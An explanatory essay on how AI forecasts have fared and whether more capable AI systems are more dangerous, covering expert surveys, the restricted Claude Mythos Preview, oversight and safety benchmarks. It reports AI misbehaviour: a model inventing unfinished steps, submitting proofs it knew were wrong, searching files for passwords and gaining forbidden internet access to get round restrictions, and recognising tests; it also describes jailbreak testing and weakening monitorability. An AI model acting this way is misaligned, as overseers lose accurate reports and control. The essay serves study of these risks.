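One of LEAP's most striking early results was a reporting error. In its first survey, in 2025, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

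But respondents were estimating what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not the probability of each scenario. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have given the same answer as someone who considered 23% the most likely share.

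Critics pointed this out on the forum where the announcement appeared. In December 2025 the institute corrected both the announcement and the full report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The corrected version says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Readers can't derive a probability of rapid progress from that figure, but they can from the answers to LEAP's 2026 question about AGI, which asked for a probability.

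Another problem was that no scenario described less progress than the slow one, which included AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. The label "slow" may have nudged respondents who expected less than that towards expecting more. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this.

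The slow scenario also proved too pessimistic in places. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs. By the autumn of 2026, AI had already surpassed that in mathematics. A single scale from slow to rapid works poorly when AI advances much faster in some fields than in others.

### How forecasters have changed their minds

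FutureSearch compared about 15 forecasts, most from named individuals, at several dates. Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasters moved their expected date for AGI earlier. During 2025, several moved it later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved it earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Forecasters can reasonably revise their forecasts, but if they can predict which way they will revise one, they should make the change now. FutureSearch's author admits to having a feeling about the direction of the next revision.

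In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August he moved it to November 2027. Much of the April change came from data showing faster growth in time horizons. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of the April change.

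By August the group had three ways to estimate the date, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue. Kokotajlo got similar answers from all three and took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

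Surveys of larger groups may have a different bias. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put their milestone 24 years away, and LEAP's experts put theirs equally far away in 2026. The respondents and definitions differed, so this could be a coincidence. But if experts were responding fully to events, three years of fast progress should have brought the milestone closer.

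### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Forecasts about the mid-2030s can't be scored yet, but shorter-term ones can. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Two of the benchmarks in the table below, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, consist of very hard mathematics and programming problems, respectively.

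| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
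| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical forecaster was further off. In Todd's view, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that what the companies promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

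The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, the same month AI Impacts released the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

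The researchers' forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, on a question within their own field. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's experts disagreed widely in 2025, when a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

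Todd had reasonably but wrongly expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case because proofs can be checked. The result is strong evidence that AI can find original solutions where success is easy to verify, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

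Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misread low benchmark scores as a sign that models were further from solving the tests than they were. If a model's performance grows by a constant factor, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% in one period will double from 10% to 20% in another, rather than rise to 12%.

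The timing of the exercise also favours Todd's conclusion. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October. By then, a rising figure could already have passed its forecast, showing that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline passes. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. A count of misses made before the deadline will therefore include too few overestimates, although the forecasts for mathematics and programming were still far too low.

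"Almost everyone" is also too strong, because some people did see the progress coming. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent to one survey had expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. That forecast was already higher than Todd's for 2026. The survey was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on general programming. Its misses were again mostly underestimates, including computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

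Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even a forecaster who knew the benchmark scores in advance would have been wrong to infer mass unemployment from them. Companies have to reorganise their work before a capable model changes how much they produce, and there is no evidence so far that they do this as quickly as the models improve.

### Predictions that came too soon

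Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest ones. Five had been settled by September 2026, and the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the other four, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021, Anthropic head Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce.

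Highly publicized predictions are not a representative sample, and a prediction that comes true a few months late is recorded as a miss in the ledger. Todd instead measured how late the companies' predictions were, which partly explains the more favorable verdict. A one-year delay matters little to someone planning for 2035, but hospitals still need radiologists five years after the deadline in Hinton's prediction.

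The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. These figures suggest that people who follow AI closely can't reliably predict specific events even a year ahead, though they don't show whether the misses were too early or too late.

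The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but that his median was 2028 and other members of the team had later medians. Readers often miss this and take 2027 as the date the team expected. The post suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

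The AI 2027 scenario has held up well, though events have mostly lagged behind it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and by August the range was 70% to 90%. Some of the scenario's other predictions were wrong. The Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and the leading American companies are less secure against hackers than it predicted.

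An average like 75% can hide large differences. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmarks and data centres were raising the average. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Todd's figures support this. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

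Then in November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up, the most important number in the forecast, was five months ahead of the scenario. In February it had been far behind. AI research probably did speed up a lot in those nine months, but such a large change also shows how little anyone knew about the true figure in February. Lifland and colleagues had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

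Another forecast can be tested soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. A comment on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a longer range from Anthropic's leadership, of 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". These forecasts at least have definite dates, though Redwood Research had to supply a more precise definition before anyone could test the first one.

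### From 18 months to ten years

The record of the past 18 months says most about forecasts in which progress had already begun to slow. Take three possibilities that someone in early 2025 considered equally likely:

- Progress is about to slow.
- Progress stays fast until 2030 and then slows.
- Progress stays fast until at least 2036.

If the fast progress of 2025 and 2026 was five times as likely under either of the last two as under the first, the first falls from 33% to 9% and the other two rise to 45% each. The evidence makes an early slowdown much less likely. It doesn't change the odds between the other two, which lead to very different worlds in 2036, because both imply the same progress over these 18 months.

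Counting the misses can also be misleading. Higher scores in mathematics, better programming and longer time horizons all came largely from the same improvements in training, so a forecaster who underestimated one was likely to underestimate the others. Ten such misses are closer to one or two independent mistakes. If that method of training reaches its limits, forecasts adjusted for recent errors will be too high in all of these areas at once.

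Few forecasting records cover longer periods. The best may be AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their forecasts with events and found that, on the simplest summary, the experts had been "just right". That is encouraging, but the milestones were narrow, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and the same series of surveys later gave the 2054 forecast for mathematics. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has a track record on AGI itself. Skill at predicting next year's benchmarks may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

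The forecasts differ more on dates than on whether AI will become much more capable within about ten years. In 2023 Anthropic based its case for AI safety work on a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. LEAP's experts, the most cautious of the recent groups, give about a 20% chance of a demanding version of this by 2039. They answered before the mathematics results and expected a slowdown that had not begun. A chance of 10% to 20% by the mid-2030s is therefore a reasonable lower estimate. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is much less secure because it depends heavily on one partly redacted assessment, but it will be the first of these forecasts to be tested.

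## Do more capable systems pose more danger, or less?

A forecast that AI will become much more capable supports safety work only if capable systems can do serious harm. Some people expect more capable systems to be safer. Airliners have become larger, faster and far safer since the 1950s, and a model that understands its instructions should make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't.

The two sides are often talking about different quantities. The harm to expect from AI in a year is roughly

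*N* × *f* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of occasions on which something could go badly wrong, *f* is the fraction of them on which it does, and *D* is the average damage. Optimists mostly point out that better systems lower *f*. Pessimists answer that people give a better system more work and less supervision, which raises *N*, and that it can do more damage when it fails, which raises *D*. If *f* halves while *N* and *D* both double, the expected harm doubles, even though each task has become less likely to go wrong.

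Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include two separate problems: people may be unable to tell that a system's work is bad, and a system may pursue something its users never wanted.

### Misuse

An attacker needs a motive, the skill to plan an attack, the means to carry it out and a way past the victim's defences. Many more people have the motive than the skill, and the shortage of skill protects everybody else. A capable model can supply the skill if it has the relevant knowledge and the attacker can get it to help.

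Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and work with them in a laboratory, where advice is of limited help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Although these results don't show that the models would have helped, they meant that the companies could no longer rely on the simplest safety argument, that the model has too little knowledge to make a difference.

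Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so a model could in principle carry out every step itself. According to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in real attacks.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers look for "jailbreaks", ways around the refusal. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the institute, a UK state body that tests frontier models, needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request) in one generation of models. A later generation took them several hours, about 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts several hours to break will stop a curious teenager, but an organised group can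 still get past them.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model too good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and test results, describes how it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model for cybersecurity, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic's main safety policy did not require the restriction.

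Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's announcement was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the announcement had praised together, both of which an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is writing an exploit, the code or input that uses a known flaw to gain access.

Epoch AI found a jump in AI models' ability to write exploits. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had reported that the two models were equally good. According to Epoch AI, this was because some of the published tests used an early version of Mythos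 Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and other tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A far better model could explain the rise, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use, and a sudden increase in searching would have turned up more flaws with older models too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and software.

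The closest thing to such a test was a search of curl, a widely used code library whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

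Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms. The model can often write an exploit for a flaw it suspects, which proves that the flaw is real. This can save a lot of work because people have to check every report. If the share of correct reports rises from one in ten to four in five, a team checks an average of 1.25 reports for each real flaw instead of ten.

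Independent testing supported the main finding. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, with the largest gains on multi-step simulated attacks. On one simulated network, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every earlier model had failed all ten. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended system.

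On this evidence, capability increased the potential for harm. How much harm follows depends on who has the capability first and how quickly they use it. A seven-month lead over the trend means a typical leading model would reach the same level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 allowing for Epoch AI's interval. Withholding the model therefore gave software companies only months to prepare. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

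Sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a catastrophe. That is reassuring about GPT-5.5, but less so about Mythos Preview, which was much better at writing exploits. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster than they do now to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

### Loss of oversight

Anthropic compares people judging a more capable AI to a chess novice who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. This problem begins in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high rating. While the raters have more expertise than the model, work that looks good to them usually is good. Once the work is too advanced for them to judge, it can look good without being good, and training then strengthens the appearance of quality. The same thing happens after release, when users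 approve work they can't check.

A more capable system can make fewer mistakes overall but more that a reviewer misses. Suppose a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, which leaves unnoticed errors in 1% of tasks. A better model gets only 4% wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the reviewer catches half of them. Unnoticed errors then rise to 2% of tasks, and the reviewer will probably trust this model more than the first.

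*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the AI Security Institute in December that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes invented steps it had not completed, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew to be wrong. Anthropic wrote that the model's competence made these cases harder to spot, though its staff could still detect them. For the first time, the company held a model back for a 24-hour safety review before its own staff could use it widely. The review did not catch the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when employees used the model for long, real tasks.

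Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous capability could also go undetected before release, because leading models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The company thought this was low enough for the results to remain informative, but the suspicion may still have changed how the model behaved in those transcripts.

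People do supervise experts they can't match. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique but can ask for a second opinion or look up how earlier patients fared. Checking work is often easier than doing it, as with a proof that a computer can verify. Greater capability sometimes makes work easier to check, as when Mythos Preview proves a flaw is real by exploiting it. Oversight is most likely to fail where results take years to appear or where experts disagree about what a good result is, as in much of research, policy and management.

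### Unintended goals

Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train models on an imperfect substitute, such as passing a set of tests. A model may then learn to pursue something slightly different from what its developers intended. This hardly matters in a weak model, because it gets stuck at the first obstacle. A strong planner looks for a way round the obstacle, which its users want unless the obstacle is a safety rule. If the model also works alone, with passwords and permission to act, there may be nobody in a position to stop it.

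Anthropic said that by essentially every measure it had, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had ever trained, yet it rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because the experienced one takes them up harder mountains. In the formula, *f* went down while *N* and *D* went up.

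The fall in *f* is the part that has been measured. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, deceptive behaviour fell by more than half, as did testers' success rate at getting the model to help with misuse. The model did not refuse more harmless requests. Reckless actions became rarer but tended to have more dramatic consequences.

Even a very low rate of misbehaviour can produce many attempts to get round restrictions. Anthropic's monitoring found such attempts in less than 0.01% of the model's responses inside the company. If a later model produced ten million responses a day in similar settings, that rate would mean up to 1,000 attempts a day. Most of the recorded attempts were crude, and many failed. For example, when the model lacked a password it needed for a task, it sometimes searched the available files for one. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents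 during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions.

These incidents don't look like part of a plot. Anthropic found no significant evidence of a coherent hidden goal, and in the recorded cases where the model gained forbidden internet access during training, it used the access only to finish its task. But researchers who examined the model's internal activity often found signs that it represented an action as a violation of the rules while carrying it out, which is evidence against treating the incidents as innocent mistakes. Better understanding will probably reduce violations that come from misreading a rule, but it won't prevent those where the model already understands the rule.

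Anthropic judged that *N* and *D* have risen but did not measure the rise. It also has an interest in how powerful its models appear. But a company gains little by publishing that its most careful model is its riskiest, and Anthropic's admission that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems is even more awkward.

### Pressure on institutions

Courts, regulators, schools and software maintainers take time to respond to a new technology. If a law takes three years to pass and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, systems will be able to handle tasks about 35 times as long when the law takes effect as when it was drafted. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, they will handle tasks about 1,000 times as long. These trends come from checkable tasks such as programming, and many laws don't depend on what AI can do in detail. But rules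 that name specific abilities or require specific tests would be out of date before anyone had to follow them.

This can cause harm even if no system malfunctions. A company can deploy a model legally and still overwhelm an agency that has to read ten times as many applications, or a software maintainer who receives reports of more flaws than anyone can fix. The competitive races that Anthropic warned of in 2023 would add to the pressure.

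*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed the institute's LEAP panel about two such strains between 19 May and 10 June. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, experts expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. Those who gave high forecasts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

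The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would exceed $80 billion in 2031, so even the rapid-progress forecast implies slower growth. This panel has often expected AI trends to slow when they didn't, so its forecasts may be too low.

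### LEAP's forecasts of a global catastrophe

In the same survey, the experts also answered questions about a much worse outcome, in which AI directly causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

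| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total with slow progress, the total is about 7%, which leaves about 5% for pandemics, nuclear war and everything else. The other causes also account for about 5% with rapid progress. The typical expert seems to have assumed that faster progress raises the risk from AI and leaves the other risks unchanged.

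The rapid scenario can account for most of the total risk even if it is unlikely. Suppose these are the only two scenarios and the rapid one has a one in four chance of happening. The overall risk by 2050 is then 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, and 1.25 points of that come from the rapid scenario.

The table records opinions about two imagined worlds, so it doesn't show that fast progress multiplies the danger by five. The same people answered for both worlds, and nobody has observed either one in 2030 or 2100. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The fivefold ratio largely expresses that theory as a number, so it can't also be evidence for it.

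Even a perfect forecaster's answers would not measure the effect of speed, because a world in which AI advances rapidly would also differ from a slow one in other ways. Progress might have been rapid because governments imposed few checks, which would make the world more dangerous, or because the systems proved easy to control and nobody had a reason to hold them back, which would make it safer. An expert's forecast for the rapid world reflects some of these differences. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so the slow world's figures for 2050 and 2100 include the possibility that AI progresses very quickly after 2030.

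Probabilities this low are practically impossible to score as forecasts. A chance of 0.08% is one in 1,250, and a world without a catastrophe in 2030 would be the likely outcome whether the true figure was 0.01% or 5%. LEAP's earlier questions about speed had problems that don't arise here in the same form, because this time the panel gave probabilities for the event itself.

LEAP's forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. Both expert groups think that such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies that the experts see about a 31% chance by 2035. The causes they mentioned most were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Some panelists who are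 optimistic about avoiding the larger catastrophe expect such an event to frighten governments into acting in time.

The results of such surveys depend heavily on definitions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 areas of AI risk, and they gave 18 of the areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is far higher than anything in LEAP's table for 2030, but the two surveys defined catastrophe differently, so their results don't contradict each other.

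### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early test of the optimistic view against data. It examined how many safety benchmarks simply measure capability. If a benchmark does, a company can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score based on its results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that captured the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the most capable model is also the safest, and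 so on down the list, while −100% means the order is exactly reversed. For comparison, the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams correlate at about 82%.

| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| States its confidence accurately | 20% |
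| Avoids social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
| Resists jailbreaks (three kinds) | −43% to −28% |
| Avoids harming others in text adventure games | −50% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −88% to −81% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability, so the optimists are right about a good deal, including factual errors and the ability to tell what people want. But more capable models were better at recognising unethical behaviour and no better at avoiding it in the adventure games. The result in the last row of the table is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology, but that dangerous knowledge is the reason for concern about misuse.

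The most surprising result is for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation (−66%) in base models, which have had only pre-training, so the cause is probably not post-training alone, where people may reward flattering answers. A model that predicts text well may also be good at predicting that people want to hear their own opinions repeated.

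These are correlations between models that existed in early 2024, the best of which are far behind the best of 2026. They reflect developers' usual methods at the time, including how hard each developer worked on each problem, so they needn't hold for later models. For example, more capable models weren't more resistant to jailbreaks in 2024, but the AI Security Institute later measured the 40-fold gain, and Mythos Preview was both Anthropic's most capable model to that date and its hardest to misuse. Anthropic credits both the model's capability and its training methods, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

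### Do better models fail more randomly?

A benchmark score shows how often a model fails but not how it fails. That matters because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that blunders. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), a group that included Anthropic researchers, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

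They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias and no variance. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. Because it is a share, it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.08, so variance makes up 40% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04. Its total error is 0.06 instead of 0.20 and its variance is half as large, but variance now makes up 67% of the error.

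The researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its failures were. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts that ran longer than usual were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Deliberately giving models more room to reason, however, slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

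Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

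Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. This is partly good news, because a system that can't keep to a plan is poorly suited to seizing power or deceiving its operators for months. But accidents remain a concern, because METR's trend shows models taking on increasingly long tasks, where incoherence is greatest. Averaging ten attempts cuts variance to a tenth, but this isn't possible for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's records.

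The main weakness of the study is that its tasks have correct answers. Most are exams and programming problems, and the researchers believe that training rewarded roughly the right thing in each. They point out that when it hasn't, bias also includes the gap between what training rewards and what people wanted. A better model learns the training objective more exactly and varies less between attempts, so its other errors shrink towards zero, but this gap remains and the model pursues the wrong objective more consistently.

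In the incidents with Mythos Preview, the model pursued the user's goal too hard, as one would expect from training that rewards finished tasks. These incidents don't fit neatly into either category, because the model was not following a stable goal of its own, nor was it making random errors when it worked round a restriction it apparently recognised.

### What growth may solve by itself

Developers have good reason to fix faults that customers notice and that a smarter model wouldn't have, such as misunderstood instructions, false beliefs copied from the internet and careless errors on easy tasks. These faults have been declining as models improve. Someone who worries mainly about unreliable chatbots can reasonably expect the industry to fix much of the problem as part of normal business.

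Customer complaints give developers little reason to prevent misuse, because a user who gets dangerous help got what they wanted. A more capable model could also give more dangerous help. Greater capability makes refusals safer only if developers train and test for them, as Anthropic did, and users can't remove the model's safeguards. More capable models also put more pressure on institutions, and no property of a model can relieve all of it.

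More capable AI could make oversight easier or harder. Better models can help people check the work of other models, but the evidence from late 2026 indicates that monitoring frontier systems is getting harder. People who expect growth in capability to solve this problem are relying on that trend to reverse.

More capable systems pose less danger from unintended goals only if failures become rarer faster than the opportunities for failure and the consequences grow. In Mythos Preview, the best-documented case so far, the measured rate of several kinds of bad behaviour fell by more than half in one generation, but its developer still judged that the overall risk had gone up.

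## Why do safety work now and not later?

In the expected-value case for starting safety work in 2026, the only benefit to count is *r*, the extra risk removed by starting now instead of later. This could even be negative if researchers will soon have better tools and a clearer view of the problem, so even if AI becomes dangerous in the 2030s, that alone doesn't justify starting now.

### What to do early and what to do late

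In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on risks that could destroy humanity or its prospects. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn at the end that another risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her part anyway. People who start later know more about the threat and waste less effort.

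Some kinds of work lose value with delay. The earlier researchers learn that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the less work they waste. Training and better organisation are worth more at the start because people benefit from them for longer. Early work can also make later work possible. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of later work. He warned, though, that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

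Ord therefore recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject academic standing.

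The tenfold figures were guesses, and the advice depended on when human-level AI was expected. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. On those estimates, most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The decade Ord had in mind ended in 2024. By the same reasoning, anyone who now expects such systems within about ten years should already have moved much of the effort into direct work.

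### Research steps that can't be done in parallel

Ord gave one more reason to start early, though he was less certain of it than of the others. Some research can't begin until earlier work is finished, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. For example, a team might have to find out how models acquire a hidden goal, design training that prevents it, apply the training to a large model and then watch that model in use. More teams could try more methods at once, but they would still have to wait for a training run before they could study its results.

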